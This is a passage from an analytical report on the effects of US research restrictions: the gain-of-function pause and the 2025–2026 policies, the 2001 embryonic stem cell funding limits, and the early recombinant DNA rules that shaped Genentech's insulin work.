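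The government had hoped to agree on a new policy in less than a year. It held two large symposia, commissioned a risk-benefit analysis that arrived in April 2016, and waited for its biosecurity advisers, who reported that May. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each department had to create its own review system before it could fund the work again. HHS did so in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. No other department had done so by the time Epstein wrote, so the pause still applied to them.

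### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 system, a committee within HHS had to review any proposal expected to produce an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. The committee considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risk. Vaccine development and surveillance of natural viruses were exempt.

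Epstein reports that HHS reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. Two were projects that had been frozen since 2014, and HHS approved them in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. A third was submitted in 2019, and HHS funded only the parts that involved no enhanced pathogens. It rejected the fourth in 2024.

People who had helped design the system were surprised by how few cases it handled. A survey of biosafety professionals also suggested that there should have been more, since 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still thinks the answers point to many tens of institutions. He concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

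Researchers may also have stopped proposing such work. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, described a process that might well discourage others. The scientist's team applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that seemed to help the COVID-19 virus spread. Experts judged the proposal worth funding, but NIH sent it to the HHS committee over the team's objections. The team had no template for the documents the committee wanted, and submitted them in January 2024 after more than a year of exchanges with officials. In July, the team learned that the committee had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. This is apparently the 2024 rejection on Epstein's list.

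Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on the government's biosecurity advisory board, read a description of the case at Undark's request. He said he would need more information to judge whether the work was too risky, but that the review had clearly taken too long.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

A stricter policy for all federal agencies was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. Universities and other institutions had already prepared for the earlier rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, Gillum (2025) complained that these institutions now had a "policy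 vacuum".

In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined much more broadly than the 2014 pause had. The definition covered any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and changing which species it can infect. Research counted only if it could have significant consequences for society, a condition that takes a lot of judgment to apply.

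In June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. NIH said it would not consider exceptions. Grantees had twelve days to search their projects for work that NIH had missed.

NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by late July, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. By its own count, at least 22 concerned tuberculosis. In a letter obtained by the journal *Science*, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. These figures come from journalists and from an organisation that opposed the suspensions. Neither NIH's notices nor its public reply to critics gives a total, though the American Society for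 Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote of "dozens" of suspended grants in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations.

According to NIH's reply, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH leaders had asked NIAID to identify every project that might meet the definition. The institute's staff did so, but then removed the projects they judged safe. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause and left the final decisions to the coming policy. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a project that experts consider safe should have to stop while officials decide.

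The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated 20 July and released on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bars all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get funding if a new independent body reviews it and recommends support. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The prohibited research includes creating mirror organisms, so federal grantees can no longer try to make them. Work done purely on computers remains eligible unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

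A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose existing funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside it.

The policy also affects some privately funded work, because institutions that take federal life-science money must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though not having it may count against them if they later apply for federal money. A company that never wants a federal grant can ignore the policy, and the government acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere would require legislation.

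The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Those deadlines fell between mid-October and late November 2026, depending on whether the periods started on the policy's date or its release. Neither appears to have been announced by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both exist. If neither exists, some researchers have been waiting since the summer of 2025 to learn whether the ban covers their work.

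### Too broad and too narrow

Many virologists say these halts stopped or discouraged research that nobody meant to forbid. Brooke describes the influenza strain in his paused project as low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza put on hold, though he says he was not proposing to create a new virus. He suspects reviewers misunderstood the proposal.

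Seema Lakdawala, now at Emory University, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later she received some weakened bird-flu viruses. The university's biosafety officers thought the viruses fell under special controls and brought police to confiscate them. Lakdawala says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous; the university says it followed the proper procedures. She told Undark that she now avoids such risks, and that her field avoids experiments that may matter for public health. Her colleague Anice Lowen said that what funders and reviewers expect has changed in ways that no written rule explains. These changes are hardest on students, who may be two or three years into a project before they find out that it has become unacceptable.

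The tuberculosis suspensions are better evidence that the order was too broad, because they don't depend on researchers' impressions of the mood in their field. Officials flagged twelve of the awards under the heading of treatment resistance. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies look for the genes that already let the bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and that some try to weaken the bacterium. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) also notes that researchers and NIH reportedly had trouble applying the order's criteria consistently.

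Other critics say the rules covered too little research. They can point to the four reviews in seven years, and to coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 system covered that project, though it required the researchers to stop and report back if their modified viruses grew much faster than the original. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know argues from released emails that the NIH reviewers relied on assumptions instead of checking further. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to its decision, since the rules required subjective judgment. NIH says the project could not have produced the virus behind COVID-19, and there is no conclusive evidence on where that virus came from. The dispute over coverage doesn't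 depend on the virus's origin, because NIH had to decide before anyone knew what the experiments would produce.

Both complaints can be right. A funder has to classify an experiment by its expected result, which scientists often cannot predict. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on experiments that add or remove functions in pathogens. The two kinds of experiment use the same procedures and often appear in the same study, so a rule against one will hinder the other. HHS reviewed almost nothing under the narrow 2017 definition, while officials applied the broad 2025 definition to ordinary tuberculosis research.

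Some people who want tighter control share the worry about wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped organise the 2014 meeting in Cambridge, gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that implementation of the 2026 policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The microbiologists' society is more critical. It says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that might help detect or treat disease.

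### The effect nobody has measured

No study appears to have measured how the 2014 pause affected research output. Shea listed delayed results, researchers leaving the field and work moving abroad as possible effects, but wrote only five weeks after the pause began. CSET's map of the literature covers the relevant years, but its summary gives no estimate of the pause's effect.

The net-delay formula gives a rough upper limit on the delay. CSET found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of the papers. Imperiale's estimate for the riskiest work is similar, with perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide and a handful of them in the United States. If the pause had stopped half of the world's effort for three years and two months, with no displacement, it would have delayed the work by about 19 months. The real delay was probably much shorter, because some projects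 resumed early and the pause did not cover private money. But the formula leaves out researchers who avoided permitted work or never came back, and Lakdawala's account suggests that there were some.

A difference-in-differences study could compare the laboratories that received letters in 2014 with similar virology laboratories that did not. This would be difficult because 18 grants is a small sample and some of the researchers had already paused their bird-flu work in 2012. If the 2014 pause also frightened researchers in the comparison laboratories, the study would underestimate the damage.

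Interviews show that the rules deterred some virologists from permitted research, but not how many, or whether anyone else took up the questions they dropped. Virologists who lost money or had trouble with the police have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who switched topics without much regret. Virologists also cannot know what the missing experiments would have found. The anonymous scientist whose proposal HHS rejected wondered who would do such work if American-funded teams did not, and what rules those people would follow.

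## Whether restricted work moves elsewhere

The most detailed research on who takes up the work that American-funded teams drop comes from another field, human embryonic stem cells, where the US government limited federal funding in August 2001. Researchers have counted papers, citations, company projects and licensing deals, but they still disagree about how much work the country lost and how much of it moved elsewhere.

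### What the 2001 policy allowed

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists destroy the embryo to obtain them, but can then keep the cells dividing in the laboratory for years as a "line". James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated the first human lines in 1998. Congress had already barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Under President Clinton, government lawyers concluded that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could still fund research on lines that others had made without federal money. NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and planned to review the first proposals in March 2001.

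President Bush took office that January, put the proposals on hold, and announced his own policy on 9 August. NIH could fund research on lines that already existed, but not on newer ones. The limit did not apply to companies, donors or states. The policy led to the first federal grants for this research, but scientists had expected more, and the approved lines disappointed them. Only 21 of the 78 turned out to be fit for research, and laboratories mostly used four, according to earlier work cited in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014). Most had grown on mouse cells, which made them unsuitable for treating patients. A researcher who wanted to study newer lines as well had to run a separate laboratory with separate money.

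The policy created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. The policy affected a narrow field in a single country, and few scientists had expected a compromise of this kind. If they had expected it, they might have changed their plans earlier, and a comparison of the years before and after would have missed part of the effect. But scientists had reason to worry once Bush had won the election, so Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, analyse 2001 separately as a year of uncertainty.

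### How much work the United States lost

Furman and colleagues started with 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a report that NIH had prepared for Bush's review. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these 16, as a rough sign of how much research built on them, and noted whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American researchers had also pioneered that field in 1998, and it had spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001, but it faced no special restriction. Laboratories did not switch between the two fields.

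Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate that American output was 35–40% lower than expected. The shortfall was 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–03, but averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was about 21%, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Well-connected researchers recovered first. The top 25 American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average but nearly caught up after 2003, while other institutions lost 46% and had not fully recovered by 2007. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues was lower than expected only in 2001. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. State governments acted too late to start the recovery, since the first state to award research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

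The exact size of the early loss is uncertain. Researchers had begun most of the work published in 2001 before the August announcement, so the policy can't explain much of that year's shortfall. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the election, though even that left little time for an effect on publications. Their yearly estimates also show American output 36% below the comparison level in 1999, before the election, although that figure is imprecise.

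The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues replaced RNA interference with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a clear shortfall only in 2002–03, and it was 36% rather than 59%. They consider this a poor comparison because researchers could move from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, but such moves would have made the shortfall look larger. The smaller estimate seems more likely to reflect American stem-cell research in general falling behind, either because the policy discouraged related work or for unrelated reasons.

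In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) came to the much more reassuring conclusion that, after a brief early lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched titles and abstracts and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. The United States contributed 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and more than its 29% share of other stem-cell papers from the same years.

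Both studies can be right. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells published in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. Even if the policy had prevented half of the American papers in those years, the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed. Furman and colleagues measured how far the United States fell behind before it reached the position that Vakili and colleagues describe.

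The studies also counted different things. Moon and Cho note that studies based on citations tend to find an American decline, while studies of papers that made or used human embryonic cells do not. A scientist can cite Thomson's discovery without working on the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012), a study of the second kind, reports that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

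Moon and Cho's own figures even suggest that the United States gained ground. Its share of embryonic stem-cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–08, while its share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. But the 22% is based on only 14 American papers, too few for a reliable starting point.

None of these studies was designed to measure net worldwide delay, but Furman and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Although the researchers describe one estimate in their model as worldwide output compared with RNA interference, the model has a separate term for the American shortfall, so the estimate is better read as output outside the United States. It was 7% above the comparison level in 2002–03 and 28% above it in 2004–07. If most of the lost American work had moved abroad, foreign output should have risen by much more than 7% in 2002–03.

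Before the policy, American authors wrote about half of the papers that cited the core discoveries. On that basis, the world lost about seven months' output between 2001 and 2003 and regained nearly five by 2007, a net delay of two or three months. But the margins of error are very wide. Foreign output in 2002–03 could have been anywhere from 43% below the comparison level to twice that level, so the true delay might be more than a year, or zero.

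### The part of the field that the policy targeted

Bush's policy mainly restricted derivation, the making of new stem cell lines, so its effect should be clearest there. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05, then recovered to 27% in 2006–08, while the policy was still in force. The American share of papers on differentiation, in which stem cells turn into specialised cells, rose from 25% to 32% between the first two periods.

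We would expect this pattern if researchers avoided work they could not charge to a federal grant and did more of the work they could. But the three derivation shares rest on only two, five and 30 American papers. If Americans had kept their 25% share in the middle period, they would have published about nine derivation papers instead of five. China and Britain each gained about 17 percentage points in that period and South Korea gained eight, while Israel's share fell from 37.5% to 19%. A few papers either way would have changed the ranking.

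Americans wrote 70% of their derivation papers with foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of their differentiation papers. Moon and Cho interpret this as a way around the restriction. It may have been, but Americans were already working with foreign scientists on derivation before the policy. Both of the American derivation papers from 1998–2001 had foreign co-authors, and Thomson had worked with an Israeli scientist, Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor, on the original discovery. A better sign of recovery is that the number of derivation papers Americans wrote without foreign co-authors rose from one in 2002–05 to ten in 2006–08. Federal money still could not pay for new lines, so the researchers must have found other money at home or made the lines elsewhere.

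### States and foreign partners

Much of that other money came from states. In 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also began funding work on embryonic stem cells in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed a year or two later. Vakili and colleagues put state support for such research at $250 million in 2007. NIH spent about $88 million on it in the 2008 financial year. But Furman and colleagues report that by 2007 researchers had received only a limited part of the approved state money as grants.

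Until about 2007, publications followed similar trends in states with and without such programmes. They then rose quickly in the states that had started early and fell in the states that offered nothing. This split is better evidence that state money made a difference than the shares of American embryonic stem cell papers produced by California (30%) and Massachusetts (12%). Both states already had some of the country's strongest biology departments, and Vakili and colleagues do not compare these figures with the two states' shares of other research.

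Proposition 71 may have funded new work as well as work displaced by the federal restriction. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) describes it as one of several state programmes meant to fill the gap in federal funding. If Californians would not have approved it without the restriction, the restriction eventually brought in far more public money than it probably withheld. The federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, although it might have spent much more under a different president. The Californian money was also for stem-cell research in general. This is the episode's best candidate for a halt that backfired, but the money arrived years after the restriction began.

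Work also seems to have moved abroad through collaboration. Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, according to Vakili and colleagues. From 2002 to 2010, Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that foreign partners partly protected American scientists from the restriction at home.

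The comparison is less striking given where the possible partners were. Permissive countries produced 54% of the world's embryonic stem-cell papers and restrictive countries 11%, a ratio of nearly five to one. In the other two fields the ratio was about 1.5 to one, and Americans chose partners from the two groups in about the same proportion. Americans who ignored their own country's policy when choosing foreign colleagues would have ended up with much the same mix. The figure of 3.9 may therefore reflect the effect of restrictions abroad more than Americans escaping the one at home.

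These collaborations kept within the rules, unlike Martin Cline's gene-therapy treatments in Israel and Italy in 1980. Cline deceived the Israeli hospital too, so looser foreign rules do not explain his case. Going abroad distanced him from the people reviewing his plans, but American officials could still affect his post and federal grants. It is much easier for a researcher to take an experiment abroad for a few weeks than to move a career there. The two secret treatments also did little to advance the field, and American regulators did not approve a gene-therapy trial until 1990.

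### Countries with stricter rules

Other governments went further than the United States. Germany banned making new lines but allowed research on existing ones. Italy and Austria allowed neither. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as restrictive, because of their laws or strong cultural norms, and 34 as permissive. The table gives their figures for the share of papers each country or group contributed to, from 1999 to 2010 for stem cells and from 1998 to 2010 for RNA interference.

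| Country or group | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany (restrictive) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan (restrictive) | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Italy (restrictive) | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| South Korea (permissive) | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Israel (permissive) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
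| Singapore (permissive) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China (permissive) | 6% | 11% | 13% |

The restrictive countries contributed less than half as much to embryonic stem-cell research as one would expect from their record in the other fields. *Countries' Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores*, an analysis of the PubMed database, similarly gives Germany and Italy very low scores for this research and South Korea and Australia the highest.

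Japan is counted as restrictive here, although Furman and colleagues count it as permissive, as do Moon and Cho. The conclusion holds without Japan, since the other nine restrictive countries produced about 7% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 19% of other stem-cell papers and 15% of papers on RNA interference.

It is harder to say how much of the difference the laws caused. Countries ban embryo research because many of their citizens object to it, and some of their scientists probably do too, so the field might have been small there anyway. No study could compare these countries before and after their bans, as Furman and colleagues did for the United States, because human embryonic stem cell lines did not exist before 1998. Still, the contrast with the American result is large. American scientists could legally work around the restriction with other funding, while German scientists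 could not legally make new lines at home. German scientists published some derivation papers, but Moon and Cho found that these came from collaborations with other countries.

### Countries that saw an opening

The permissive countries might have high shares because they took over work that others had dropped, or they might have entered the field anyway. Dominique McMahon, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, heard evidence for the first explanation in interviews in China, India and Brazil. According to the resulting thesis, which Vakili and colleagues quote, several people in each country considered regenerative medicine a strategic field because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem-cell research. They felt that this gave them "a real chance to make a difference".

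*Pursuing endogenous high-tech innovation in developing countries* (McMahon and Thorsteinsdóttir, 2013) draws on 150 interviews from the same research and emphasises other motives. The three governments wanted more knowledge-based economies, and their doctors and patients wanted affordable treatments for chronic disease. China also had a broad programme to bring Chinese-born scientists home, and by 2011 it ranked second in the number of stem cell papers published. *Governing stem cell science in China and India* (2008) describes policies that grew out of a fear of missing an important opportunity, which a government can have whether or not a rival has held back.

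The publication figures do little to support the idea that American reluctance drew China, India and Brazil into the field. China contributed 11% of papers on other stem cells but only 6% of those on embryonic ones. If it had entered mainly to exploit the American restriction, one would expect its embryonic share to be the larger. India had 2% of embryonic papers and 1% in the other fields, a small difference given that the figures are rounded. Brazil was not among the top sixteen countries, and its researchers had to wait until 2008 for its Supreme Court to uphold the law allowing embryo research.

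Israel, Singapore and South Korea fit the idea better, since their shares of embryonic stem-cell research were two to four times as large as their shares of research in other fields. But Israeli scientists had helped to found the field before 2001, so their lead can't be a response to Bush's policy. South Korea seemed at the time to be the clearest case of a country overtaking the United States. Moon and Cho recall that American scientists were alarmed when Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had made stem cells matched to individual patients, but his claim turned out to be fraudulent.

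### A substitute for embryos

Scientists can also respond to a restriction by changing their materials. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University added four genes to ordinary mouse cells, which made them very similar to embryonic stem cells. The following year their group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, does not require an embryo.

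The case for crediting the restrictions with this invention is weak. An American funding rule did not bind a laboratory in Kyoto. Japan had its own rules on embryo research, but the disagreement over how to classify them suggests that they did not amount to a ban. Scientists also had non-legal reasons to want such cells. Some were uneasy about destroying embryos, and cells made from a patient's own tissue would match that patient. The Kyoto team chose many of the genes it tested because earlier researchers had found them important in embryonic stem cells, so a stricter worldwide halt on embryonic research might have delayed the substitute.

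A restriction could still have encouraged laboratories to switch once the substitute existed, but the longer trend in American funding is hard to explain that way. President Obama lifted the limit on new lines in March 2009, and by January 2026 NIH had approved 503 of them for federally funded research. Yet NIH's spending on embryonic stem cells levelled off after 2019, while its spending on induced cells kept rising. Induced cells were probably gaining because they were easier to obtain and needed less oversight.

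This success has since become an argument for a new halt. In a January notice, NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new embryonic lines while it assessed whether researchers still needed them. It noted that it had last approved a line in December 2023 and that laboratories were submitting fewer. Existing lines remained available. In an April letter, Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, and several colleagues urged NIH to permanently stop accepting new lines and to close its registry. The International Society for Stem Cell Research told the same consultation that embryonic stem cells remained essential and warned that the pause could disrupt clinical research on major diseases (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). The society represents scientists who use the cells, so it is not neutral. But laboratories were still using embryonic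 cells twenty years after the alternative was invented, which suggests that it replaced only part of the restricted work.

### Patents, products and people

Counts of papers leave out much of what a government might hope to gain or fear to lose, such as patents. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation held American patents on Thomson's cells, but other countries did not grant patents on them. So a company deciding where to work had a reason, unrelated to the funding policy, to prefer a foreign laboratory. Furman and colleagues think this did not distort their results, because the patent position did not change in 2001.

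Product development may have moved abroad faster than published research. Huang and Jong used a commercial database to count new cell therapies that companies took into clinical or preclinical testing. From 2002 to 2005, the number of projects started per year fell from 26 to ten at American companies and rose from five to 24 at foreign ones. The worldwide total changed little, from 31 to 34, which is consistent with work moving abroad, though American companies were ahead again by 2006. Most of the cell therapies did not use embryonic cells, and Huang and Jong did not compare them with another type of treatment, so a general shortage of investment in American biotechnology might explain some of the pattern.

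Huang and Jong also found that American projects begun in 2001–03 failed more often than foreign ones (92% against 85%). American projects did slightly better than foreign ones before 2001 and again in 2004–08. The 2001–03 difference grew when they adjusted for the type of company and project. But the raw rates mean that only about four of 52 American projects and four of 27 foreign ones survived, too few to support a firm conclusion.

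Their evidence on licensing is weaker still. The share of cell-therapy deals that involved American universities fell from 16% in 1998–2000 to 10% in 2001–03. But the total number of deals rose from 63 to 107, so the number involving American universities went from about ten to eleven. Foreign universities made no recorded deals in 2001–03, so they did not take the place of American ones.

Earlier studies that Huang and Jong cite found that scientists also moved between states and countries, towards places with better funding. Scientists who stay may also change their work. In 2010 a court briefly stopped federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and that November Aaron Levine of the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed several hundred American stem cell scientists. *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), an announcement of the results, reports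 that they had delayed projects and hiring and had found it harder to collaborate. More of them said that continuing uncertainty about the rules had substantially affected their plans than said the same of the temporary funding ban. Some of those affected worked only with adult or other uncontroversial cells, which the court's order did not cover.

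## How early genetic engineering rules favoured private companies

Biotechnology companies learned early that uncertain rules could be worse than strict ones. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, some even benefited from the rules on recombinant DNA. Genentech used a method that the rules did not cover, and Biogen found a city that had already settled its debate over safety.

### A patent filed during the moratorium

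Efforts to commercialise the new technology continued while scientists held back from some experiments. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that John Morrow, one of Paul Berg's students, had copied animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Niels Reimers, a licensing manager at Stanford University, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to let Stanford seek a patent on the basic method. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Cohen submitted the details on 24 June, a month before the call for a moratorium that he and Boyer signed. Stanford filed the application in November 1974, halfway through the moratorium.

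Stanford had already begun work on the patent application and the legal deadline was close, so the moratorium did not cause the filing. But the timing was awkward. In February 1975 Reimers recorded a discussion about how other scientists would view a university that sought to patent the method while advising them to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would disrupt the safety debate, and few people at the Asilomar conference that month knew about the application. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the key experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors.

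Caution may also have deprived Janet Mertz of some credit. Berg had postponed the experiment she was preparing in 1971, and two years later Morrow, Cohen and Boyer did the kind of cloning she had planned, with less worrying DNA. Nobody can know whether she would have succeeded first without the delay. Helling thought she belonged among the inventors, but the patents went to Cohen and Boyer.

Stanford argued that the patent would make the technology safer, because the university could require licensees to follow federal safety rules. Yi finds little evidence that this restrained anyone. But the patent did encourage investment. In March 1975 the patent office approved most of the claims to the method in its initial decision, which helped persuade Boyer to go into business. He and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976.

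### The race to make human insulin

At the time, diabetics used insulin from cattle and pigs. Genentech wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, and so did two university teams, one under Walter Gilbert at Harvard and the other at UCSF, Boyer's university.

NIH's June 1976 guidelines bound only its own laboratories and those it funded, though NIH expected others to adopt them. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 required little beyond ordinary laboratory practice, while P4 required airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of all waste and air. Under the guidelines, putting natural human DNA into bacteria required a P4 laboratory, and almost all of these were in military germ-warfare centres.

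The rule was so strict because many scientists believed that the DNA of higher organisms harboured dormant tumour viruses, which an experimenter might unknowingly copy into a bacterium. The Harvard and UCSF teams planned to take messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene, from human tissue and turn it back into DNA with an enzyme. A chemist could instead build a gene from purchased chemicals, joining its units in a chosen order. The bacteria would still make human insulin, but no unknown fragment could come along with the gene. The guidelines did not cover such synthetic DNA, according to Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*.

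Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make an artificial insulin gene. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". They practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone. NIH had refused to pay for that experiment, so Genentech did, and by August 1977 the bacteria were producing the hormone.

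Insulin was harder because it consists of two chains. The team had to build a gene for each, grow the chains in separate bacteria, purify them and join them. It succeeded on 24 August 1978. Genentech could do its share of the cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

Its rivals had to go abroad. By that summer, Gilbert's team had made bacteria produce rat insulin, which required only P3 containment. Work with the human gene required stricter containment, so they flew to England and spent a month at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls bringing "a laboratory in a kit" and having to shower on the way in and out. The experiment failed. Stern reports that the team had contaminated its source material while preparing for the trip and discovered this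 too late to start again.

Axel Ullrich, whose use of an uncertified plasmid at UCSF had caused a scandal the year before, went to a facility in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. French containment rules were slightly looser. His material was also contaminated on the way, and he soon left UCSF for Genentech.

### How much the rules decided

Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. Riggs's recollection supports that view, and so do the two spoiled trips, since neither team would have travelled if it could have worked at home. Stern puts more weight on the difference between a company and a university.

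Genentech would have gone bankrupt if its few projects had failed. When Swanson thought the insulin work was going too slowly, he sent two of his scientists to City of Hope and told them not to come back until it was done. Gilbert also had students to train, and he first gave the cloning to a graduate student, whose approach did not work. At the end of 1977 he replaced the student with a more experienced researcher, Lydia Villa-Komaroff, and the team had its rat insulin about six months later. Both university teams also had a scientific reason to prefer natural genes, which could show them how cells control protein production. They might well have chosen the same method even if the rules had treated both methods alike.

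The exemption would have been of little use without Itakura's chemistry. In 1976 Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced an artificial gene that took 24 researchers nine years to build. Itakura reduced the time for such work from years to weeks. Funding mattered too, but by the summer of 1978 it no longer gave Genentech an advantage. Biogen, a new company based in Switzerland, was paying for Gilbert's work on human insulin, and Lilly was paying UCSF.

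The dates also limit how much the P4 rule can explain. Only weeks separated Harvard's success with rat insulin from Genentech's with human insulin, so Gilbert would have had to repeat the work very quickly even if he had been free to do it at home. Stern thinks success at Porton Down might have produced a near tie, and that Ullrich would have been too late even if his experiment had worked.

But lighter rules might have changed the race much earlier, because the university teams could have started with the human gene in 1976 instead of practising on rats. The rules also slowed the rat work. Gilbert spent a year using MIT's P3 laboratory while Harvard finished its own, according to Gil's *A Scientific Race*. The rules probably explain Genentech's choice of synthetic DNA better than they explain its win.

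The exemption applied to genes built chemically, so a university team that chose this method would have had it too. Genentech itself did much of its early work in Boyer's university laboratory, which was subject to the NIH rules. Being a private company was not enough to gain the advantage, since Biogen and Lilly were also private and both had backed teams that lost.

The restriction seems to have delayed human insulin very little, because Genentech made it by a different method. It may even have brought insulin forward by steering Boyer towards a faster method. The insulin gene was small enough for Genentech's process, which Gilbert told Gil in 1978 was inefficient and suited only to small genes. Lilly, which had signed an agreement with Genentech soon after the experiment, began selling the product in 1983. By the mid-1990s it accounted for more than 60% of American insulin sales.

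Stern also notes that gene synthesis and DNA sequencing improved greatly while researchers were holding back from recombinant DNA. This is only weak evidence that the 1974 moratorium moved effort into the techniques Genentech later used, because Khorana's nine years of work must have begun long before the moratorium.

### The Cambridge moratorium

Gilbert had to borrow a laboratory partly because Harvard's plan to build one had become a political fight. In June 1976 a Boston newspaper reported that some Harvard biologists considered the planned P3 laboratory unsafe. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had quarrelled with the university for years, called public hearings.

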